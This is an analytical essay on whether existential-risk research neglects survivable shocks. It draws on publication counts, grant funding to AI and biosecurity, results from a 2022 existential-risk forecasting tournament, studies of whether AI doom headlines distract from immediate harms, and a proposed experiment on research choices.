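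Jehn and colleagues suggest a different reason. Nuclear weapons and ecosystems already had large research communities before anyone used the term "existential risk", and those communities kept their own vocabulary. Subjects that became prominent in the past two decades, such as AI, were more likely to develop inside the field. By contrast, Boyd and Wilson found that 69% of mentions of existential hazards in the United Nations digital library concerned nuclear war.

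This could be a sensible division of labour, but it only works if the specialists read each other. Most research on nuclear war has no bibliographic connection to existential-risk research, which is a reason for concern. The missing connection doesn't prove that the specialists are unaware of each other's work, because the search looked only for documents that use existential-risk terms, and a physicist who models nuclear winter has little reason to use them.

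The same limitation affects the whole count. An economist who studies how bank failures spread is unlikely to write "global catastrophic risk", so a search for that phrase favours people who think about extremes. The search also missed some of the field's own work, such as a paper Jehn co-wrote on growing seaweed for food after a nuclear war, which mentions neither term. The count of zero for great-power conflict is also misleading, because Founders Pledge and 80,000 Hours had published long reports on the subject online.

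AI is probably undercounted for a similar reason. Researchers post much of their technical work on internet forums, and Kirchner and colleagues found that only a small fraction of it reaches academic outlets. Suppose 38 of a year's 150 papers are about AI. Adding 100 forum posts that contain serious AI research would raise AI's share from about 25% to 55%.

Estimates of the field's size depend on the database used. Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, searched two commercial databases for work up to 2024. Scopus had 455 documents for "existential risk" and 131 for "global catastrophic risk", and Web of Science had 244 and 76. OpenAlex returned several times as many, partly because it also searches the full text of some papers.

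A few people can change these counts a lot. The food-security cluster hardly existed before 2015, when two papers on how to feed everyone after a global disaster appeared. A small group, many of them at the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), has since written most of the cluster's papers. This suggests that a neglected subject needs a few committed researchers and a donor more than a change in the field's philosophy. Two of the review's authors, including Jehn, work at ALLFED, and another, Luke Kemp, co-wrote *Democratising Risk*. This may incline them to want more research outside AI, though they published their data and code so that others can check the counts.

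### An early citation count

Cremer and Kemp had made a rougher comparison, of citation counts, in *Democratising Risk*. On 10 May 2021, Google Scholar listed 1,046 citations for Bostrom's 2002 and 2013 papers combined, and 24 for *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, in which Liu and colleagues argued for studying vulnerability and exposure. Cremer and Kemp took this as a sign that Bostrom's approach still dominated the field, though they called the comparison imperfect.

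The ratio of 44 to 1 exaggerates the difference, because Bostrom's two papers had been collecting citations for much longer. They had been available for about 19 and 8 years and averaged 39 citations per paper per year. The paper by Liu and colleagues averaged about 8 a year over three years. The annual ratio is therefore about 5 to 1, which is still large.

A citation also doesn't imply endorsement, because people who write about existential risk usually cite Bostrom for the definition, even if they go on to criticise it. The figures are good evidence that most researchers learned the subject through Bostrom's categories, but they don't show how many avoided studying survivable shocks as a result.

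### Where the money went

Grants are a better guide to priorities than citations, because a donor who gives money to one project can't spend it on another. Cremer and Kemp also added up the grants that Open Philanthropy had made by 1 December 2021. The donor gave more recent figures, under its new name, in Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*:

| Period | AI | Biosecurity |
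|---|---|---|
| All grants up to December 2021 | $196 million | $99 million |
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

The first row covers several years, and each of the others covers one. The categories may also differ. The later AI figures cover technical safety, security and the training of new people, while Cremer and Kemp noted that some of the earlier AI grants had little to do with existential risk. Funding has still grown a great deal. In August 2026 alone, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to its AI work, more than it had given to AI, biosecurity and other global catastrophic risks combined by the end of 2021.

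Grants for global catastrophic risks in general, the third category in Cremer and Kemp's list, came to just over $37 million, or 11% of the total. Any work on wars, food supplies or failing institutions would probably fall in this category. According to Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities*, the fund that now covers work outside AI and biosecurity has given more than $400 million. Much of this apparent elevenfold increase may come from putting grants for fellowships, career advice and the effective altruism movement under a different heading. The fund pays for all three, and Open Philanthropy used to call the team that supports people entering the field "Effective Altruism Community Growth (Longtermism)".

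Open Philanthropy knew about the missing subjects. On a page for potential partners, it listed preventing major wars, stockpiling food and improving resilience to "unexpected shocks of all kinds" as possible aims, but wrote that it did not have a strong understanding of how more money in this area would reduce risk. That is a reasonable ground for caution, but it is partly circular, because someone has to fund the research that would improve that understanding.

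It is less clear that AI took money away from smaller disasters. Grants for biosecurity have grown about fivefold since 2024, nearly as fast as those for AI, and they support defences against ordinary pandemics as well as extreme ones. The same donor, Coefficient Giving, also funds work that has nothing to do with extinction. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, with about 40% going to AI and biosecurity and much of the rest to causes such as global health. AI grants also grew while AI itself was advancing rapidly, which could have persuaded a donor with no special interest in extinction to spend more.

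One donor's judgement has had great influence. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million for AI safety in 2025, nearly three-quarters of what the listed funders gave. Coefficient Giving's own figure is $351 million. The Bulletin's is higher because it also counts grants from the fund for other catastrophic risks, so the same grant can appear as AI spending in one count and as general spending in another.

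Smaller funders have moved in both directions. Founders Pledge set up a fund that concentrates on great-power conflict. *Announcing the Founders Pledge Global Catastrophic Risks Fund* describes international stability as something that affects several of the largest risks, which is what Ord calls a risk factor. The Long-Term Future Fund, by contrast, is closing after making more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million since 2017. Its grants averaged about $42,000, which might support one researcher with an unusual idea. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* presents a replacement devoted to AI, with about $1 million to start, so someone who wants to study food prices will probably need to find funding elsewhere.

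### New causes and old thresholds

The field's scope has nevertheless widened since 2018. Ord conceded in 2020 that effective altruists had neglected climate change. Researchers at the Cambridge centre published work on critical systems, moderate eruptions and climate feedbacks, and it became harder to describe the field as the study of separate threats. Sundaram and Mani, who both work there, follow Beard and Torres in dividing its history into three overlapping waves. The first consisted of scientists alarmed by particular technologies, and the second of philosophers concerned with humanity's long-term future. Researchers in the third draw on many disciplines and treat catastrophe as something that can emerge from a highly connected world.

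This approach has also reached the United Nations, whose disaster-risk office published a briefing note in 2023, *Hazards with escalation potential*, on how hazards can grow into global or existential catastrophes. The office and the International Science Council, which represents scientific organisations, had commissioned a review from Sundaram and Mani to inform the note, and the Cambridge centre released the review in May 2025. The review defines existential risk as the potential for hazards to cause extinction or irreversible collapse "either directly or indirectly". This wording makes explicit the indirect causes that Bostrom's definition never excluded.

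The range of causes studied has widened much more than the range of outcomes. Sundaram and Mani still use the common threshold of 10% of humanity killed, though they also count events that could change humanity's future course. *Climate Endgame*, which did a lot to promote research on cascades, set its threshold at 25% to separate unprecedented catastrophes from ones like the Black Death. So a researcher can now start with a bad harvest or a regional war, but usually has to explain how it might lead to hundreds of millions of deaths.

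Food research is an exception. In 2025, Wescombe and colleagues proposed the term "global catastrophic food failure" for a worldwide shortfall of 5% or more over a period of years. They chose this threshold, which is far lower than mass death, because a shortfall of that size might overwhelm the usual methods of many governments.

Different thresholds can also make people seem to disagree more than they do. Sundaram and Mani mention an argument by Cassidy and Mani that the chance of a civilisation-threatening eruption this century is as high as 1 in 6, compared with Ord's 1 in 10,000, and that estimates as low as Ord's discourage spending on volcanoes. But Ord was estimating the chance that an eruption would cause an existential catastrophe. If only one in 1,700 of these eruptions permanently ruined humanity's prospects, both figures would be right. A government deciding whether to monitor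 volcanoes should use the higher figure, while someone who works only on existential risk could reasonably use the lower one.

Whether the field neglected survivable shocks also depends on who counts as part of it. Sundaram and Mani list only four university institutes that mainly study existential or global catastrophic risk, one of which has closed. Their longer list of related organisations includes the World Economic Forum, whose yearly survey of global risks covers recessions, inflation and wars between states. If the Forum counts, the field has studied survivable shocks for many years.

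The Global Challenges Foundation, a Swedish charity, is also on the list. Its 2026 report covers climate change, biodiversity loss, weapons of mass destruction, AI in military decisions, and asteroids, according to the World Academy of Art and Science. Future Earth's *Global Catastrophic Risk Threatens Earth’s Stability, New Report Warns* (2025) names the earth scientists who contributed to the sections on ecological collapse and Earth system stability. Ecological collapse is one of the subjects that Jehn and colleagues found surprisingly rare in the field, so the report's emphasis on the environment is unusual.

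## Forecasting records and experiments on attention

Publications and grants show which subjects the field chose, but they are poor evidence of how worrying about extinction affects someone's judgement. Critics often assume that people who worry about extinction forecast ordinary events badly, or that the worry makes them pay less attention to smaller harms. Researchers have tested both ideas, but mostly on people other than those the critics have in mind.

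### The 2022 tournament

The best evidence on forecasting comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the US-based Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Of its 169 participants, 89 were "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions about events up to two years ahead. The other 80 were experts: 32 on AI, 12 on biological risks, 12 on nuclear weapons, 9 on climate and 15 on long-run risks in general. Participants answered 59 questions, or 172 counting each part separately.

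*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes how participants first made forecasts alone. They then debated in groups made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and later in mixed groups, and could revise their forecasts at each stage. Because forecasts for 2100 can't be checked for decades, the organisers also paid bonuses to people who wrote persuasive arguments and correctly predicted what other participants would say.

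The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. These are the median estimates for the period up to 2100, with each expert figure for a particular danger coming from specialists in that danger:

| Danger | Catastrophe, superforecasters | Catastrophe, experts | Extinction, superforecasters | Extinction, experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 9% | 20% | 1% | 6% |
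| AI | 2.1% | 12% | 0.38% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 4% | 8% | 0.074% | 0.55% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.8% | 3% | 0.01% | 1% |

The experts were more pessimistic than the superforecasters about every outcome in the table, especially the more severe ones. They thought a catastrophe about twice as likely and extinction six times as likely. The experts expected roughly three catastrophes in ten to end in extinction, compared with one in nine for the superforecasters. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what happens after a disaster has killed 800 million people, and the evidence on recovery doesn't cover disasters that large.

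People who gave high estimates for one danger usually gave high estimates for the others, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. One would expect the opposite if fear of AI pushed other dangers out of people's minds. This is only mild evidence against displacement, since some people may be gloomy or give large numbers whenever someone asks them for a probability. The wording of a question also affects these estimates. In a separate survey, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about a million times lower when they answered in odds instead of percentages. Experts who had already thought about the subject were probably less affected, but nobody had checked by how much.

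The tournament changed few minds. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their existing views, and did so more freely when they were unlikely to be proved wrong. They point out that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. The institute also found that the most and least worried participants largely agreed on 45 shorter-term indicators.

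This counts against the idea that concern about extinction spoils ordinary forecasting, because the worried people's short-range forecasts looked much like everyone else's. It is less reassuring about their long-range forecasts. If someone estimates the probability that a financial crisis will lead, decades later, to a war with engineered weapons, nobody can check the estimate in time to correct them. But Karger and colleagues' explanation could apply to sceptics too, since people who dismiss distant dangers are also unlikely to be corrected.

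### Accuracy after three years

By mid-2025 the answers to 38 of the 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) reports that superforecasters were about as accurate as experts answering questions in their own subjects. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, small enough to be due to chance. Educated members of the public did much worse, scoring 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

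The comparison between experts and superforecasters helps test the charge because the experts were much closer to existential-risk research. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meeting, against 9% of the superforecasters, and 44% had spent more than 200 hours in the previous year on work related to existential risk, against 11%. If that kind of work badly damaged people's judgement of ordinary events, the experts should have scored worse. But they also knew more about the subjects, which could have made up for some damage, so equal scores don't quite rule it out.

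The institute tested this more directly by comparing each participant's accuracy in predicting the next three years with that person's estimates of long-term risks, including extinction. The correlations were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. This is good evidence against a large effect, but a true correlation of about 0.15 in either direction could easily have produced the same result by chance, even if all 169 participants had supplied usable forecasts.

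Both groups made large mistakes, and their errors suggest a different kind of bias from the one critics describe. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a probability of 2.3%, and experts 8.6%. Across that question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and experts 24.6%. The experts did worse than the superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to be capturing 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air each year by 2024, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. The experts also underestimated the price of hydrogen made with renewable electricity by more than the superforecasters did.

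In these examples, the experts expected faster technological change, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI and less accurate on climate technology. The AI and climate specialists were different people, so they may simply have been optimistic about their own subjects. Such optimism is probably common among engineers and has no obvious connection with extinction.

A bigger problem with using the results is the range of the 38 questions, which covered bioweapons, nuclear weapons, renewable energy, carbon capture and AI. That list doesn't include recessions, banking crises or conventional wars, so the tournament has so far tested people on very few events like those the field is accused of overlooking.

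Scores from a few calm years would be uninformative about such events anyway. Forecasting researchers often score a probability by squaring its distance from the outcome, counting an event that happens as 1 and one that doesn't as 0, so that lower scores are better. Suppose that some shock has a 5% chance of happening each year. In a year without it, someone who said 5% scores 0.0025, while someone who said it was impossible gets a perfect 0. When the shock comes, they score 0.9025 and 1. Over 20 years with one shock, their averages are

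$$\frac{19 \times 0.0025 + 0.9025}{20} = 0.0475 \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{19 \times 0 + 1}{20} = 0.05$$

The person who denied the danger looks slightly better until something happens, and only slightly worse afterwards. Something similar seems to have happened in the tournament, where individual forecasters failed to beat a simple rule that nothing would change, partly because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not occur. Taking the median of all the forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not beat a rule that extended existing trends.

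The next group of answers, due in 2030, should be more useful, although the questions are still few. One is how many international public health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths will occur by then. Both experts and superforecasters expected about two. Humanity would survive an epidemic that killed 10,000 people, so this question does cover a smaller shock. Another question concerns the use of nuclear weapons.

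Better scores on short-run forecasts may never do much to settle the long-run dispute. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed about whether AI endangers humanity and asked them to find events before 2030 that would change their minds. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. Learning the answer to one of the best questions they found would close only about 5% of that gap on average. If people can disagree this much about the century while expecting much the same from the next few years, accurate short-run forecasts are weak evidence about which of them is right.

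### The funder that failed

In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its founder was later convicted of fraud. FTX had paid for the Future Fund, a grantmaker that opened that February. Effective altruists ran it to improve humanity's long-term prospects. The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *A simple point about existential risk* (Marginal Revolution, 2022) that hardly anyone connected with the fund had seen the existential risk to the fund itself, although they were as close to it as anyone could be. That made him sceptical of their ability to predict existential risks to more complex and distant systems.

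The two uses of "existential risk" have little in common beyond the phrase. Predicting a fraud requires access to a company's accounts and a good sense of whether its managers are lying, while estimating the chance that an engineered virus escapes requires knowledge of laboratories and biology. Failing to predict the fraud therefore doesn't show that an estimate about the virus is wrong. The argument is appealing because nobody can test forecasts of human extinction, whereas people have already failed to predict a fraud.

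How much anyone should conclude from the failure depends on how many competent people would have made the same mistake. FTX had raised about $2 billion from investors, some of them among the most experienced in the business, and forecasters on the public prediction site Metaculus had put the chance of its losing customers' money at about 1.3%. Suppose that a team with good judgement would have missed the danger 90% of the time, and a team with poor judgement 98% of the time. Someone who began with even odds that the fund's staff had poor judgement should then raise that probability from 50% to

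$$\frac{0.98}{0.98 + 0.90} \approx 52\%$$

Cowen could reply that the fund's staff should have done better than outside investors, because their whole programme depended on one young company in a notoriously unstable industry. If a good team would have missed it only half the time, the probability rises to about 66%. That assumption seems too harsh for the fraud, but not for the possibility that the money would run out for some other reason, since cryptocurrency firms often fail and the staff needed no inside knowledge to prepare for that.

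A better version of Cowen's point is that most people around the fund never estimated the chance of a collapse at all. In disaster researchers' terms, the fund had a large exposure to FTX and few defences if FTX failed, and people could have noticed this without foreseeing the fraud. This resembles the complaint that the field neglects vulnerability and exposure. The collapse even had some effect on the field's main subject, because it abruptly removed money for research into existential risk.

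Still, the professional investors also missed the fraud, and they weren't preoccupied with extinction, so that preoccupation is a poor explanation for the mistake. Trust in a generous donor who shared the staff's ideals explains it at least as well. Cowen blamed "hubris and human frailty" for many real existential risks and said he would rather invest in talent and good institutions than in fine-tuning predictions. Someone who cares a great deal about extinction could follow that advice, and it is fairly close to what critics have asked the field to do.

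### Headlines about doom and nearer harms

Critics of AI companies often say that talk of human extinction distracts people from bias, misinformation and lost jobs. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three preregistered online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic danger, described the harm it does now, or emphasised its benefits, and then said how much various risks concerned them.

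Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe. They did not make people less worried about immediate harms, which remained the greater concern.

Finding no effect is only informative if the experiments were large enough to detect one. If each had 3,600 participants, split evenly among the three kinds of headline, comparing two groups of 1,200 would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.11 standard deviations. On a five-point scale where answers typically vary by about a point, that is a drop of roughly a tenth of a point. A large distraction effect would therefore have been hard to miss, but any single experiment could have missed a very small one.

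A more serious limitation is that survey respondents can say they are "very concerned" about both extinction and bias without giving anything up, while a government with one bill to pass or a researcher with one year of funding has to choose. The participants also read only a few headlines once, whereas people in the field may spend years reading about extinction and discussing it with colleagues who care about it too.

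Hoes concluded only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, the University of Zurich reported. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* takes the result further, saying that the claim of distraction "simply is not true" and that one should generally assume such claims are false. That is fair about what survey respondents worry about, but the experiments didn't examine parliaments, newspapers or grant committees.

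Much of the remaining disagreement is about those institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts Hoes and Gilardi's result with work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI make documented harms less visible. It concludes that the experiments are evidence against distraction in individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Both findings can be right, because a ministry might drop a project on biased software to make room for one on catastrophic risk even if all its officials remained worried about bias.

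Showing that this had happened would require evidence about what the ministry would otherwise have done. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) makes this objection to the usual examples. One is the surge of investment in AI that accompanied warnings of extinction, but the release of ChatGPT could have caused both. The paper accepts that some distraction is possible if people talk very abstractly, discuss only systems that do not yet exist, and explicitly play down current harms. This suggests that how people present extinction may matter more than whether they mention it. Bostrom's old warning against "feel-good projects" would count as explicitly playing down current harms, but most papers on asteroid defence would not.

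### Worry and attention

An older psychological idea underlies the distraction argument. In 2006 the psychologist Elke Weber drew attention to a "finite pool of worry", the hypothesis that people can only worry so much, so more concern about one danger means less about another. One of her examples was farmers in Argentina, who worried less about the climate as they worried more about politics. The 2008 financial crisis also seemed to fit the hypothesis. In 2012 Lyle Scruggs and Salil Benegal argued that economic insecurity was the most likely reason public concern about climate change fell during the recession.

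COVID-19 allowed a stronger test, because it frightened almost everyone at the same time. Darrick Evensen and colleagues surveyed the same 1,858 people in Britain in April 2019 and June 2020, which makes their results more convincing than a comparison of two different samples. They found little sign that concern about climate change had fallen, as it should have if people had a fixed amount of worry and the pandemic had used up much of it. Respondents rated climate change a bigger threat than the virus, though the first wave of infections had already subsided in Britain by June.

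The pandemic did change what people talked about. Oleg Smirnov and Pei-Hsun Hsieh examined Twitter from 2019 to 2021 and found fewer posts about climate change on days with more COVID-19 cases and deaths. They interpreted this as support for a finite pool of worry, because the remaining posts also expressed less fear and anger. But people may post less about something without caring less about it. In 2023, Matthew Sisco, Weber and colleagues examined attention and worry separately, using surveys from several countries along with news and social media. They found evidence that attention is limited but little evidence that worry is. Weber's involvement is reassuring because she had done more than most to popularise the original hypothesis.

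The distinction matters for existential-risk research because scholars' work depends more on attention than on worry. Someone who spends a year modelling asteroid impacts cannot spend the same year on food prices, however worried they are about both. The dip in the field's work on other risks in 2020 looks like a result of limited attention.

But in nearly all of these studies, a pandemic, a recession or a political crisis took attention from a slower and more distant danger, whereas the field's critics say that a distant danger took attention from nearer ones. Losing a job may distract people from the climate much more easily than the reverse. Hoes and Gilardi tested the direction that the critics care about and found no displacement, but they measured worry. Research on attention suggests that displacement could still occur among people who think about extinction for a living.

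### Testing researchers directly

A direct test would have to study the people who choose research topics and make them give up some topics to pursue others. A donor could run one with a real call for research proposals. Every applicant would receive the same budget, deadline and list of possible subjects, including banking crises, conventional wars and epidemics as well as asteroids and engineered viruses. The call would differ only in its stated purpose. Half of the applicants, chosen at random, would read that the programme aims to prevent human extinction, and the rest that it aims to reduce harm from global disasters. Both groups would see banking crises on the list, so a difference in their proposals could not be due to only one group being reminded of them.

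If the first group proposed fewer projects on survivable shocks, this would show that the goal affects what people study, but not that it blinds them. They might have considered a banking crisis and reasonably decided that it contributed little to extinction. To test for blindness, the donor could give all applicants the same short description of a crisis before they chose a topic, and an hour to list ways it might make later disasters worse. Judges who did not know which purpose each applicant had read would score the lists. If the first group had only set priorities, its members should find at least as many plausible routes as the others, since finding them would be part of their job. If they found fewer, the critics would have good evidence that the goal had narrowed what they noticed.

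The same applicants could also forecast some ordinary events over the next two years, such as government defaults, bans on food exports, deaths in particular wars and the spread of known diseases. *Improving judgments of existential risk* (2022), a proposal for better tournaments, recommends holding people accountable for short-term accuracy while looking for new ways to make progress in long-term debates. It describes a scenario in which a war between great powers in the 2030s kills at least 600 million people, and forecasters could be asked about the intermediate steps. To learn whether long involvement in the field makes a difference, the donor would compare people inside it with epidemiologists, economists and political scientists of similar training and experience. This comparison would be weaker evidence than the experiment because people would not be randomly assigned to the groups.

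Finding enough applicants would be difficult. If 30% of proposals normally concerned survivable shocks and a focus on extinction cut that to 20%, the donor would need nearly 300 applicants in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The tournament found only 80 suitable experts across all its subjects, and about half dropped out. With 100 applicants in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a much larger effect, such as a fall from 38% to 20%. Several donors could pool their calls for proposals over a few years, or include doctoral students who have not yet chosen a topic. Students might also be better subjects, because established researchers have already spent years deciding what to leave out.
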